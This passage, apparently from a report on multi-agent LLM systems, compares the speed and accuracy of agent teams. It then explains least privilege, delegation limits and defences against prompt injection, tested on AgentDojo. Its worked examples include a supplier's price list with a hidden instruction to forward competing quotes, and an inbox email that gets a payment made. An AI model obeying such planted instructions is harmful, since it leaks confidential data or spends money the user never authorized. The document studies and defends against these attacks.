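| GSM8K | 5.4 s, 87.5% | 10.6 s, 89.9% | 32.3 s, 93.3% | 11.7 s, 93.7% |
| HumanEval | 10.2 s, 84.7% | 20.4 s, 86.3% | 47.3 s, 93.4% | 21.0 s, 95.4% |
| MATH | 10.2 s, 50.6% | 27.6 s, 51.9% | 60.7 s, 50.8% | 28.4 s, 53.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 2.7 s, 54.5% | 10.5 s, 58.7% | 46.7 s, 64.3% | 14.8 s, 66.3% |

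Shi and colleagues report a time saving of 55.6 to 75.6% compared with MaAS, the most accurate of the three other learned systems but not always the fastest. Compared with the fastest of the three on each benchmark, the saving is 53 to 68%.

LAMaS was still slower than one agent answering directly, taking between 2 and 5.5 times as long. It also cost between 2.5 and 10 times as much, but was 2.7 to 11.8 percentage points more accurate. Compared with self-consistency, LAMaS cost less on all four benchmarks, was more accurate and took about the same time on three of them. Some of that advantage may come from training on similar questions and, for programs, from being able to run tests.

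Only part of the time saved comes from training for low latency. When Shi and colleagues trained the same system without a latency objective, it needed 15.8 seconds on GSM8K, still less than half the fastest rival's time. On three of the four benchmarks, it kept roughly three quarters or more of the advantage over that rival. A cleaner estimate comes from adding the LAMaS training and controller to two of the rival systems, which kept their own ways of building graphs. Their latency fell by 27 to 39% with almost no change in accuracy. Adding a plain time penalty without the accuracy floor, the critical-path weights or the controller reduced latency by only 2 to 11% and lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 5.3 points.

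### M1-Parallel: racing several teams

M1-Parallel suits tasks that can't be divided, because it gives the whole task to several teams of agents at once, each with its own plan. It accepts the first answer and stops the other teams. In *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents*, which describes the system, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) observe that a task often has several valid plans of very different lengths. To find the birthplaces of US presidents, for instance, one team may scroll through a long Wikipedia page while another finds a site with a ready-made list.

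Each team was a copy of Magentic-One, a Microsoft system with an orchestrator, two agents that handle web pages and files, an agent that writes code, and a program that runs the code. The baseline was a single copy, so the experiment compares one team with several teams and does not test a lone agent. The model was GPT-4o, and the tasks were the 165 validation questions of GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches, files and many steps.

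Three teams with early stopping finished 1.6 to 1.8 times faster than one team, solved about as many tasks, and cost 1.7 to 1.8 times as much. Five teams were 1.8 to 2.2 times faster than one at 2.2 to 2.6 times the cost, so the two extra teams added only a little speed. Three teams cost less than three times as much as one because they all stop early. If they stop 1.7 times sooner, each runs for 1/1.7 of the usual time, and the total work is 3/1.7, or about 1.8, times the usual amount.

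The same teams can also be used to improve accuracy. In aggregation mode, M1-Parallel waits for several answers, and a model reads the logs and chooses one answer. With three teams, this solved three more of the 53 easiest tasks, five more of the 86 in the middle group and one more of the 26 hardest. It cost 2.5 to 3.4 times as much as a single team and was usually slower, because it had to wait for the slowest team. Asking the model for different plans was not clearly better than letting it plan several times independently, probably because some plans included needless steps only to make them different.

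Racing is harmless when teams only have to answer a question, but teams racing to buy chairs could place duplicate orders. The firm could have the teams race on the research and let a single buyer place the order, but then the race would shorten only part of the job.

### One agent with an equal budget of thought

If a team's advantage comes mainly from extra computation, the advantage should disappear when a single agent gets the same amount. Tran and Kiela (2026) tested this in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, using questions that require several linked facts. They fixed the number of thinking tokens, the text a model generates before it answers. A single agent received the entire budget, while the agents in each of five team designs shared it. One design gave subtasks to parallel workers, and another had two agents debate.

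They also give a theoretical reason to expect the single agent to win. Let Y be the right answer, C the full context and M the messages that agents make from it. Since M is produced from C alone, it can't contain more information about Y than C does:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).

Here *I* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. An ideal agent with all the suppliers' documents would therefore do at least as well as one with only the readers' summaries.

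The inequality holds for a reader that makes full use of its context, and real models don't do this. If a model overlooks things in a long text, a good summary can help it more than the original. The argument also covers only information already in C, so it doesn't apply when a subagent opens a catalogue that the lone agent never had time to read.

In the experiment, the single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, where no system could reason usefully. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% across four models and two sets of questions, compared with 38.0% for debate and 34.2% for parallel subtasks. Some raw scores were higher with several agents. On one set, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.0% alone and 66.0% as either a debate or a sequence of agents. But Tran and Kiela found that the Gemini interface did not enforce budgets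 reliably, and that several calls produced more visible thought than one call under the same nominal limit.

*OrchBench* clearly shows the exception for badly used context in simulation. It compared a team with one agent on the same 50 task graphs under different context limits. With 16,000 tokens, the single agent had to compress its history repeatedly, and the team's quality score was 0.302 higher. With 128,000 tokens, the team's advantage shrank to 0.007, and the single agent scored higher on the graphs with 10, 20 and 50 tasks. Current models have long contexts, so this reason for splitting work probably applies to fewer tasks than it used to.

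### Nine studies under one accounting rule

A fair baseline can change the result of a completed experiment. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) checked which resources nine published studies had held equal. Many comparisons set a team against a greedy answer, which a model produces in a single pass by taking the most likely word at each point. The team beat the greedy answer in 123 of the comparisons that also had a baseline with several sampled answers, but in 53 of those 123 it only tied with or lost to the sampled baseline.

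The audit cites results from a study of debate that show how this happens. On average, a single run scored 67.0%, and five agents that debated scored 71.5%, an apparent gain of 4.5 points. A simple vote over the answers those agents gave before debating scored 74.7%. The debate must therefore have made the result worse, and it used more computation than the vote.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi turns this into a rule. Researchers can credit a gain to coordination only if the team beats a baseline that uses at least as much of the chosen resources, and they can rule out a gain only if a baseline does equally well without using more than the team. In the audit, teams were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate than sampled or budget-matched baselines. Teams were less accurate on average in eight of the nine studies, and the exception used a different category of baseline.

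The audit counts latency as a separate resource, alongside thinking tokens, total tokens, money, samples and tool use. No comparison can hold all six equal at once, so a debate that loses at equal tokens might still beat a longer chain of thought if both have to finish within a minute. In many of the audited comparisons, every agent sees the whole question, so communication can't add evidence as it could among agents that read different suppliers' documents.

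### Newer models building whole programs

All nine models in the main experiment by Kim and colleagues now have successors. The closest test with recent models is *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026), which compared one agent with a main agent that could start up to 20 subagents. The agents had to write an entire program or library, and hidden tests determined the score. One of the two benchmarks, ProgramBench, also gives agents a working copy of the original program, so they can compare its output with their own program's.

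Using subagents raised the share of tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points on 30 randomly drawn tasks from each benchmark, but cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much. The gain on ProgramBench stayed in this range with GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, and a smaller replication with Claude Opus 5.5 showed similar patterns. At equal cost, the single agent scored at least as high.

On hard ProgramBench tasks the gain was larger, and Lyu and colleagues looked for its cause by giving a single agent some of what a team has. When rebuilding a database tool called atlas, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped at 47% of tests passed alone and reached 77% with subagents. But a single agent reached 75% when given one extra instruction, to probe the original program thoroughly before starting and check everything it had recorded before finishing. Most of the team's apparent benefit therefore came from extra checking,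 which one agent could do for a fraction of the cost.

The newer GPT-6.1 Sol did more checking without being asked. It passed 88% of the atlas tests alone, and subagents added only two percentage points. This is consistent with the general idea that teams gain less as single agents improve, but it doesn't support any particular threshold. On the other benchmark, NL2Repo, which has no original program to check against, subagents did not help more on hard tasks than on easy ones.

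Teams did better in longer runs. Lyu and colleagues chose three hard tasks and kept a single agent and a team working on them for up to 20 hours of agent time. The team eventually overtook the single agent at equal cost, unless the team's code broke. The single agent tended to keep making small edits to the same code as its conversation grew, and restarting it with an empty conversation helped it progress faster early on. Teams also divided their code into more files, which seemed to help most where the single agent had put nearly everything in one. The study covered only three selected tasks, and these long team runs cost about $500 each on average with GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with less than $20 for a run that ended when the agent judged its work finished.

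Large teams do much better when comparisons hold clock time equal instead of cost. *Agensh* (2026) tested self-organizing teams of up to 1,024 agents, and every run had six hours and used GPT-5.6 Sol. On five demanding software tasks, one agent passed 19.3% of the tests on average, 8 agents passed 20.7%, 32 passed 26.5% and 128 passed 28.8%. Larger teams also reached a given score sooner. This is the most direct evidence here that current agents can save time by working together on a large job.

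The two results are compatible, because 128 agents working for six hours can use up to 768 agent-hours, while one agent uses six. A firm with a deadline might use the extra agent-hours to gain nine and a half percentage points, but the trade-off would be less attractive to a firm with a fixed budget. The gain from eight agents was small, so a modest team may not deliver most of the benefit. On pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, the score rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024.

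## Why each agent's inputs, tools and outputs need limits

In the experiments above, a mistake lowered an agent's score on a test. An agent that orders office chairs can lose its firm's money or send the firm's confidential prices to a competitor, and a larger team has more agents that could do so. The harm each agent could do depends on what it can read, which tools it has and who acts on its output, all of which the system's designer controls.

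The case for limiting each agent's inputs, tools and outputs is based mostly on reasoning about how systems are designed. We can use this reasoning to work out which actions a limit rules out if the software enforces it, but only experiments can measure how often limits stop attacks in practice.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Least privilege is the rule that each part of a system holds only the authority its present task needs. It is one of eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder listed in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Its main purpose is to limit the damage from accidents and errors, so it is useful even if nobody attacks the system. In one of their examples, an airline's reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names they know, but cannot print a passenger list, so a police request for the list has to go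 to the right level of management. Another principle, fail-safe defaults, is that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. If a designer forgets a rule, the system then refuses legitimate access, which somebody will probably notice, instead of leaving a gap that goes unnoticed.

A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its valid authority for someone who lacks that authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) introduced the name with a story that Hardy called nearly true. Tymshare, which sold time on its computers, let customers run a compiler that had permission to write to files in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory contained the billing records. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and when one of them entered the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote the records.

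The compiler was allowed to change the billing file, although the customer was not. Tymshare had given it authority to write the statistics, and the customer had given it authority to write the debugging output, but it had no way to indicate which authority it was using. A list of forbidden file names would not have worked, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users had good reasons to write there. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs needed more than two.

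Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that both identify a file and permit its use. A customer who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability for the output file. The customer has no capability for the billing file, so cannot give the compiler one.

### An agent with outside text and broad authority

Suppose a single agent handles the chair purchase, with access to the order form, the firm's mail account and all three suppliers' quotes. Supplier B's price list contains a line in tiny print asking purchasing systems to forward all competing quotes to a certain address. If the agent follows this instruction, supplier B has succeeded with a prompt injection. The agent is then a confused deputy, because supplier B has used it to send mail from an account that supplier B can't access itself. The firm has also ignored least privilege, because reading a price list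 doesn't require a mail account, and this excess access increases the damage that supplier B can do by confusing the agent.

Tymshare's compiler received the file name in a field meant for file names. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that an agent instead receives the harmful request inside a document or an email, and that the model's response to it can vary from run to run. In their example, a user authorizes an orchestrator to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one message asks for a payment. The orchestrator passes this request to a finance subagent without mentioning that the user only authorized reading. The finance agent has a valid credential, so every identity check succeeds and the payment service pays, although nothing has checked whether the user wanted to pay anyone.

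A rule that agents must ignore all instructions in documents would be too broad. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) note in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that a tool's documentation is itself instructions, and that an agent summarizing a software issue may rightly decide to include a second issue that the first depends on. Whether a new instruction is acceptable depends on where it came from and how much it changes the task.

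Training can make models better at this distinction, but Christodorescu and colleagues warn that if a model refuses improper requests 99% of the time, attackers can exploit the other 1%. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Surapani and colleagues therefore want a separate program to check every tool call before it runs, with the model's training as a first filter. The limits below rely on such a program because an agent that has misread its instructions may also misread its limits.

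### Limits on inputs

The designer has to decide which data each agent receives, which sources the data comes from, and how far later agents may trust it. For example, when a firm is buying chairs, the agent that reads supplier B's offer needs that supplier's price list and terms. It does not need supplier A's quote or the highest price the firm would pay, and withholding those figures prevents the agent from leaking them. Sources matter because an agent that can search the open web may pick up text from anyone who has published a page about supplier B's chairs.

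A trust label records where a piece of text came from, so that a later agent does not mistake a supplier's claim for the manager's instruction. Saltzer and Schroeder describe an early system, ADEPT, that labeled each new file with the highest secrecy classification of any data that went into it. The equivalent for trust is to label each output with the lowest trust level of any of its inputs. The analyst's comparison would then have the same untrusted label as the price lists, even though the analyst is the firm's own agent.

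Surapani and colleagues keep two records for this purpose. The first tracks who delegated authority to whom, and the second tracks where each piece of content came from and where it may go. The checking program checks both when an agent calls a tool. If the call places an order, for example, the delegation record shows whether the buyer may place it, and the content record shows whether a supplier's text could have prompted the order.

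Applying untrusted labels strictly would block the purchase, since any choice between suppliers depends on what the suppliers wrote. The designer therefore has to define a step that turns untrusted data into something the buyer may act on, such as an automatic check that the price is a number within the budget, a person's approval, or both.

### Limits on tools

The simplest way to limit tools is to control which ones an agent can see. Surapani and colleagues add two narrower limits. An agent can use a tool only if the current step needs it, and only with permitted arguments, which are the values the agent enters when it calls the tool. The buyer might see the order form but be able to use it only after the analyst has chosen a supplier. The form might accept only suppliers A, B and C, a quantity of 500 and a total within the budget, so the buyer couldn't use it to order 5,000 chairs.

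*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends changing the available tools at every step. If a plan is to add up a cost and then email the result, the agent should have only the calculator during the first step, so that nothing it reads during that step can make it send an email.

Limits can also apply to the operations an agent may perform with a tool. For example, Tomašev and colleagues describe permission to read particular rows of a database without changing them. Hardy's idea of capabilities could limit access to files in a similar way. A general file tool accepts any file name, including that of a confidential contract, while a tool that opens only supplier B's folder has no field for naming a different one.

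An agent's powers can grow without anyone at the firm changing them, because another company may run the server behind a tool and change what the tool does. Surapani and colleagues recommend a new approval whenever this happens.

### Planning before reading

An orchestrator that chooses each step after reading the last result lets outside text influence what it does next. In the plan-then-execute design, a planner writes the whole plan from the user's request before any agent opens an outside document, and an executor then carries it out. According to Del Rosario and colleagues, the planner may need no tools.

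For the chairs, the plan might be to read three price lists, extract the same items from each, compare them, and order from the cheapest supplier that can deliver in time. A sentence in supplier B's price list cannot add a step that sends mail, because the executor takes its steps only from the plan.

This protects the sequence of steps but not the data that passes between them. Supplier B can still win the order by misstating its price. Del Rosario and colleagues describe an agent that follows a plan to find a company report online and email a summary to the chief executive. An attacker who controls the website cannot add a step but can get a fraudulent message into the summary, which the agent then emails as planned.

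A fixed plan is also less flexible. If supplier C's price list refers to a separate freight schedule, the plan has no step for opening it. The planner could add one, but if it reads supplier C's text to do so, it is again exposed to injected instructions.

Del Rosario and colleagues describe a partial remedy that uses two models. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and returns only data in a strict format, and the planning model never sees the original text. The reader for supplier C could choose "another document needed" from a fixed list, and the planner could add one reading step. This works only for needs the designer anticipated.

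### Limits on outputs

For each supplier, a strict format might contain the price per chair, the freight charge, the delivery date, a code for the terms of return, and a page number for each item. A request to forward competing quotes doesn't fit any of these fields, but much of this protection disappears if the form also has a free-text "notes" field that the analyst reads. If the freight field is compulsory, the checking program can reject a form that leaves it blank, which guards against honest mistakes such as the report that left out supplier B's freight charge. The format cannot show whether a price is true.

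Redaction removes details that the recipient doesn't need. For example, the firm's order system might return bank details along with the order number when the buyer needs only the number. Surapani and colleagues treat redaction as another application of least privilege, since everything a tool returns becomes part of the model's context and may appear in a later message.

Del Rosario and colleagues want the system to wait for a person's approval before an irreversible act such as a payment. The idea is old. Saltzer and Schroeder mention files that can change only if two users agree. How useful an approval is depends on what the approver sees. A manager who sees only "Order the chairs?" cannot catch a wrong quantity. The request should show the supplier, quantity, total with freight, and the page the price came from. The software should then make the approval valid only for those values, so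 the buyer cannot change them afterwards.

### Limits on time, spending and shared files

An agent can keep its authority after finishing the task that required it. If the buyer places its order at noon but has access until midnight, it has twelve hours of access it doesn't need. Surapani and colleagues point out that a call may be valid as the first step of a task but not as the fiftieth, after several agents have handed the work on. The buyer's permission should therefore cover one order and end when that order goes through.

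Tomašev and colleagues suggest caps on transaction value for agents that have not yet earned much trust. The cap has to apply to the running total, because a buyer limited to £60,000 per order could still place four orders of £55,000. The software must keep that total where no agent can edit it. Computing costs need a limit too. UT Austin's *Parallel subagents*, a set of lecture slides on programming with several agents, makes the person in charge responsible for setting a token budget and a maximum number of simultaneous agents before any of them start.

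Agents that run at the same time can also damage each other's work, even if each has only the permissions it needs. Suppose the reader agents for suppliers A and B both open the same comparison sheet, add a row and save the whole sheet. The second save overwrites the first, so one supplier's row is lost.

The UT Austin slides give a test for this kind of conflict. If R is the set of files a task reads and W is the set it writes, tasks 1 and 2 are independent only if

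W₁ ∩ (R₂ ∪ W₂) = ∅ and W₂ ∩ (R₁ ∪ W₁) = ∅.

Both tasks may read the same file, but neither may write to anything that the other reads or writes. The readers fail this test if they write to a shared sheet, but pass if each writes its own report and the orchestrator merges them.

In the method the slides teach, an agent claims a task by creating a folder with the task's name. This works as a lock because the operating system lets only one agent create the folder. Each agent then edits a private copy of the project. A script merges the copies only if their tests have passed, and then tests the merged version.

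Private copies of files prevent overwriting, but agents' tasks may still depend on each other in ways that a list of files does not show. For example, two agents could edit different files that both rely on prices excluding tax, and one agent could change its file to include tax. Two buying agents that share a budget also depend on each other, so the software would have to make each one reserve its amount before ordering.

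### Passing authority down a chain

Privilege attenuation is the rule that authority may shrink along a chain of delegation but never grow. Let P be the parent's authority, N the authority that the subtask needs, and C the authority that the child receives. The rule is then

C ⊆ P ∩ N.

A child agent's authority must lie within both its parent's authority (P) and what its task needs (N). Suppose the orchestrator may read all three suppliers' documents and sends a reader agent to supplier B. The reader doesn't get the other two suppliers' documents, because they are in P but not in N. If supplier B keeps its terms on a portal that the orchestrator may not open, the portal is in N but not in P. The reader can't open it either, so the orchestrator has to ask the manager. Since each child's authority lies within its parent's, the last agent in a chain can never have more authority than the original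 grant.

Taken literally, the rule means that the orchestrator can give the buyer the power to order only if it has that power itself. This is awkward because the orchestrator also reads reports that draw on suppliers' text, which could mislead it. The firm could avoid the problem by having the manager authorize the buyer directly, which makes the manager the parent in the formula. It could instead let the orchestrator grant ordering authority without being able to place orders itself, but a misled orchestrator might then authorize the wrong order.

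*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) turns delegation into a check that software can run at each request. An agent may open a document only if some person has access to it, a valid chain of delegations leads from that person to the agent, and the agent is working in a part of the organization that covers the document. Ibrahim and Li prove that their system never authorizes an agent unless all three conditions hold. The proof does not guarantee that authority narrows at every step, because whoever writes the policy defines what counts as narrower.

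Ibrahim and Li distinguish several types of delegation, most of which a designer can combine:

- Full delegation lets an agent do everything the delegator can do.
- Scoped delegation covers only some actions or resources, such as reading supplier B's documents.
- Conditional delegation applies only while a stated condition holds, for example that the request comes from the firm's own network. Temporal delegation, which has a time limit, is a special case.
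- Depth-bounded delegation lets authority pass through at most K further agents. If K is 0, the reader for supplier B cannot delegate at all. If K is 1, it can bring in a translator, but the translator cannot bring in anyone else.
- Group delegation requires several approvals, such as those of two out of three managers for a large order.

Designers also choose when to give an agent permissions. Tomašev and colleagues would give agents standing permissions for routine tasks whose effects are easy to reverse. For high-stakes tasks, they prefer just-in-time permissions, which an agent gets only when needed and only for the duration of the immediate task. If the buyer gets the order form only after the manager's approval, an injected instruction that arrives an hour earlier cannot cause an order.

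When a delegation is revoked, every agent further down the chain has to lose the access that came from it. Suppose the manager cancels the purchase after a reader has brought in a translator. If the translator has its own access token, valid until midnight, it can keep opening documents. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the system to cancel every active token along the chain as soon as it detects suspicious behaviour. In Ibrahim and Li's design, the system searches again for a valid chain at each request, so removing the manager's delegation to the orchestrator cuts off the agents below the orchestrator. However, an agent keeps its access if another valid chain exists, for instance because the finance director has also delegated to it, so a manager who wants to stop an agent has to find all of its chains.

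Saltzer and Schroeder observed that revoking access immediately may severely disrupt someone who is using a file, but letting them finish may be unacceptable if the file is sensitive. By the time the manager revokes an agent's access, the agent may already have copied the sensitive figures into a report or sent an order that the supplier will not cancel.

### Roles and permissions in the chair purchase

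The table applies these limits to the chair purchase, which has a budget of £60,000 including freight. The human manager starts the buyer by approving the proposed order.

| Agent | Can read | Can do | Output | Authority ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | The manager's request and the completed forms | Start the readers and the analyst, and ask the manager for approval | A proposed order | When the manager decides |
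| Reader, one for each supplier | That supplier's documents | Open the documents, with no further delegation | A fixed form with price, freight, delivery date, returns code and page numbers | When it submits the form |
| Analyst | The three forms | Calculate, with no outside access | A, B or C, and the total cost | When it submits its choice |
| Buyer | The approved order | Submit one order with the approved supplier, quantity and total | The order number | After one order, or at the end of the day |

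If supplier B's price list contains the hidden request for competing quotes, the reader agent can't comply, because it has no other supplier's quotes and no mail tool. The form it fills in has no field for passing the request to the analyst. The orchestrator has no access to the order form, so even if it is misled, it can only propose a bad order to the manager.

A false price is harder to stop. If supplier B lists chairs at £90 each but later charges £110, the reader will report £90, the analyst may rank B first, and the manager will see a plausible total of £45,000 plus freight. No limit in the table detects this, but the limits still restrict the firm's exposure to one order, for a total that a person has approved. The manager can also use the page number to check the price against the source.

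### Powers that no single agent holds

Every agent in a system can satisfy least privilege while the system can still do something nobody intended. Suppose the firm adds an agent that reads confidential supplier contracts and answers questions about them but cannot send anything outside the firm. It also adds an agent that sends mail to suppliers but cannot open contracts. Each has only the access it needs. But if the two can exchange free-form messages, the contracts agent can include supplier A's discount in a message and the mail agent can send it to supplier B, a disclosure neither could make alone.

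An attacker could cause this by hiding a line in a contract that asks for the discount to appear in every summary. It could also happen by accident if the mail agent, while negotiating for a better price with supplier B, asked what supplier A charges and quoted the answer.

Ibrahim and Li give an example in which a planner lets one agent read a design document and another change the firm's code. The document might contain an instruction to push the code to production. The reading agent lacks permission to do this, but the coding agent has it. If the reading agent repeats the instruction in its report and the planner acts on it, the push could pass every permission check.

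The same problem can arise within one agent. Surapani and colleagues note that reading a sensitive file and sending an email may each be permitted, but together they could leak the file, so a check has to cover earlier steps as well as the current one. Combining information can be harmful even if nothing leaks to outsiders. An assistant with access to someone's calendar, location, email and contacts might infer a relationship that none of those sources reveals on its own.

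*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes reviewing the powers that agents can reach through each other. The reviewer draws a map with an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write to something the second reads. If two agents can message each other directly, the map has arrows in both directions. This applies even if one only assigns work to the other, because the agent that assigned the work will read the result, and text in the result can influence it. Each agent's effective authority includes the actions of every agent it can reach along the arrows.

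To keep the map manageable, Parisel retains an arrow only if the two agents' powers lie far enough apart in the organization. The distance between two resources is

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1).

Here D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, counting the whole firm as 0, and F is a multiplier from 1 to 2 that rises with sensitivity. Contracts in the legal department and a mail account in sales share only the firm, so D is 0 and d is at least 0.5. For two resources in the same department, D is at least 1, so d is at most 0.25 even with the highest multiplier. The firm sets the threshold, and a value of 0.5 would keep the arrows between the contracts agent and the mail agent but drop those between agents that work within a single department.

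Parisel describes this as a measure of possible exposure, which does not show that any data has flowed or that one agent can command another. It may also flag too much in a centralized system, where every subagent exchanges messages with the orchestrator. With a low threshold, the map could show nearly every agent as able to reach every other. The map is probably most useful for finding channels that the firm should narrow.

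An agent that can only choose from a few fixed answers reveals very little with each one. If the contracts agent may only answer "A", "B" or "C" when asked which supplier has the best terms, each answer conveys at most about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3), whereas a free-form page could contain most of a contract. The information still adds up over many answers, so the number of questions needs a limit too.

The firm could instead keep free-form messages and have the software label all of the contracts agent's output confidential. The mail tool would then block any message that draws on that output. Searching outgoing mail for confidential phrases is a weaker safeguard, because an agent can paraphrase them.

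### The case against tight limits

Applying least privilege requires knowing which permissions a task needs. Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with phone apps, whose developers can list the necessary permissions in advance because each app has a fixed purpose. An agent's purpose becomes clear only when the user makes a request. To comment on an issue in GitLab, a site where programmers manage code, an agent needs permission only to open that issue and write in one comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, and by then its context may contain untrusted text. Clearing the context before working out the new permissions is safe but discards useful work.

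Ordinary requests are also vague. Surapani and colleagues give the example of "triage these tickets", which describes a goal without specifying any permitted operations. Existing permission systems don't solve this problem, since permission to read files usually doesn't specify which task it is for.

A firm can start its agents with narrow permissions and let them ask for more. If a reading agent finds that supplier B's freight charges are on a carrier's website, it could ask for access to that one page. The decision should depend on the manager's request and the firm's rules, because otherwise a supplier could write text that argues for wider access. This works well when agents need extra permissions only occasionally. If most tasks need them, the agents will spend much of their time waiting, and the firm should widen the initial permissions.

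Wider access can also produce better work. An agent that can read only supplier B's own documents won't find a news report that the chairs collapse. Christodorescu and colleagues accept that designers face a trade-off between performance and restriction. Here, the firm could add a separate agent that searches the web and returns only "recall found" or "no recall found", with a link for the manager. But this works only if someone thinks to check for recalls beforehand, and an open-ended investigation would be hard to divide up this way.

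Limits can also block legitimate calls. If a check wrongly refuses 1% of legitimate calls, a task with 20 checked calls has an 18% chance of at least one refusal (1 − 0.99²⁰). A refusal on the critical path delays everything after it. Loosening the rules one exception at a time creates other problems. Hardy recalls that at Tymshare, each new permission to open files made some secure program insecure, and each new restriction broke some legitimate program. The conditions for opening a file eventually contained fourteen logical operators.

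Saltzer and Schroeder recommend small, simple protection mechanisms because unwanted access paths don't show up in normal use, so someone has to find them by inspection. This is one reason to keep an agent's limits simple. An order form that accepts three suppliers and one quantity is easier to inspect than a long policy that tries to anticipate every legitimate purchase. Surapani and colleagues want researchers to judge limits by their false denials, delays and burden on users as well as by the attacks they prevent.

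Waiting for approval can use up the time that parallel work saves, and people get used to approving requests. Surapani and colleagues warn that people who get too many requests tire of them and choose broad options such as "remember my approval". But if requests are too rare, agents keep authority that no longer fits the task.

Ibrahim and Li propose matching the control to the risk. Low-risk reading would need only a narrow permission and a log, medium-risk operations would go through an automatic check, and a person would approve payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. The automatic checks should add little delay. In simulations of company file-sharing and chat systems with up to about 786,000 recorded relationships, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds, so a hundred checks at that speed would take less than a second. In the largest simulations, adding the rules for agents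 roughly doubled the average checking time, because some checks were much slower than the median.

The risk of one agent's action can depend on what other agents do, which makes actions harder to sort by risk. Even reading a confidential contract is safe without approval only if the reading agent's output cannot reach the agent that sends mail.

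## What tests of restricted agents have found

Researchers test limits on agents by giving them ordinary tasks and planting hostile instructions in some of the material the agents read. They count how many tasks the agents complete and how many planted instructions they carry out. Both counts are needed because an agent that refuses every task would also carry out none of the planted instructions.

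The common benchmark for these tests is AgentDojo, from 2024. Its 97 tasks take place in four simulated settings: a bank account, the chat program Slack, travel bookings, and an office workspace with email, a calendar and files. In an attack run, something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, contains an instruction to do something that would benefit an attacker. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out that instruction.

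The measured success rate depends on whether the tester counts individual attacks or tasks. Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, ran AgentDojo's 609 attack cases on GPT-4o without any defence, and 39% succeeded. But the benchmark tries several attacks on each task, and at least one succeeded on 73% of the tasks.

### Four defences

In each of these defences, a program outside the model enforces the limits:

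- Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI), the system that Kim, Choi and Lee built, keeps outside text away from the agent that holds the powerful tools.
- Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, check every tool call against a list of rules that a model writes for the task.
- Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, trace where information came from before a tool acts on it. Their system is called SEAgent.
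- Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, hide dangerous tools until the task needs them and a trusted step has authorized them. They call this risk-aware causal gating.

| Defence | Test | Successful attacks | Usefulness | Added time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFI | Extended AgentDojo, GPT-4o | From 81% of tasks to 0% | Tasks completed fell from 81% to 62% | 63% more time, 91% more tokens |
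| Progent | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | From 39.9% of attacks to 1.0% | About the same | One or two extra model calls after each tool call |
| SEAgent | AgentDojo for attacks, API-Bank for usefulness | From 39.1% of attacks to 0% | Correct tool calls between 8 points lower and 4 points higher | Between 18% less time and 7% more |
| Causal gating | RiskGate, seven models | From 25% of attacks to 0% | All tasks needing authorization completed, with or without gating | 17% more tokens |

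These rows can't be used to rank the defences because the tests differed. PFI's figures count tasks on which any attack succeeded, including attacks that Kim, Choi and Lee added. Causal gating was compared with an agent that already had a filter on its tools, while the other defences were compared with undefended agents.

### PFI: separating the reader from the tools

PFI divides an assistant into two agents. The trusted agent has all the tools but does not see untrusted text. If a tool returns a supplier's price list, PFI stores the text and gives the trusted agent only a label for it. To find the price, the trusted agent sends the label and a requested format to an untrusted agent, which can read the text but has few tools or none. The answer comes back as another label, which the trusted agent can enter in an order form without seeing the price.

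A false price could still reach the order form this way, so PFI alerts the user whenever untrusted data is about to enter the final answer or an operation that the untrusted agent may not perform. It also requests the user's approval before the trusted agent follows instructions found in outside text.

Kim, Choi and Lee tested four models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Without Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI), at least one attack succeeded on 39% to 81% of tasks, depending on the model. With PFI, no attack succeeded, but each model's task completion rate was 15 to 20 percentage points lower.

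Whether PFI is worth using depends on how much hostile text an agent meets. Without PFI, GPT-4o completed 81% of tasks, but it both succeeded and withstood every attack on only 12%. With PFI, it did both on 62%. A firm that almost never receives a hostile document would mostly notice the 20-point drop in task completion.

Much of that loss seems to come from models mishandling the labels, so newer models might lose less. Kim, Choi and Lee examined 108 tasks that failed only with PFI. In 55% of them the trusted agent used a label incorrectly, and in another 21% it sent the untrusted agent a poor query.

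The count of zero successful attacks also depends on the user. The test counts an attack as stopped if PFI raises an alert, because the user may then decide not to proceed. Attacks that used false or misleading data rather than planted instructions succeeded on 45% of GPT-4o's tasks without PFI, and alerts are PFI's main protection against them. If users chose to proceed after one in ten of the alerts these attacks raised, the attacks would still succeed on roughly 4 or 5% of tasks.

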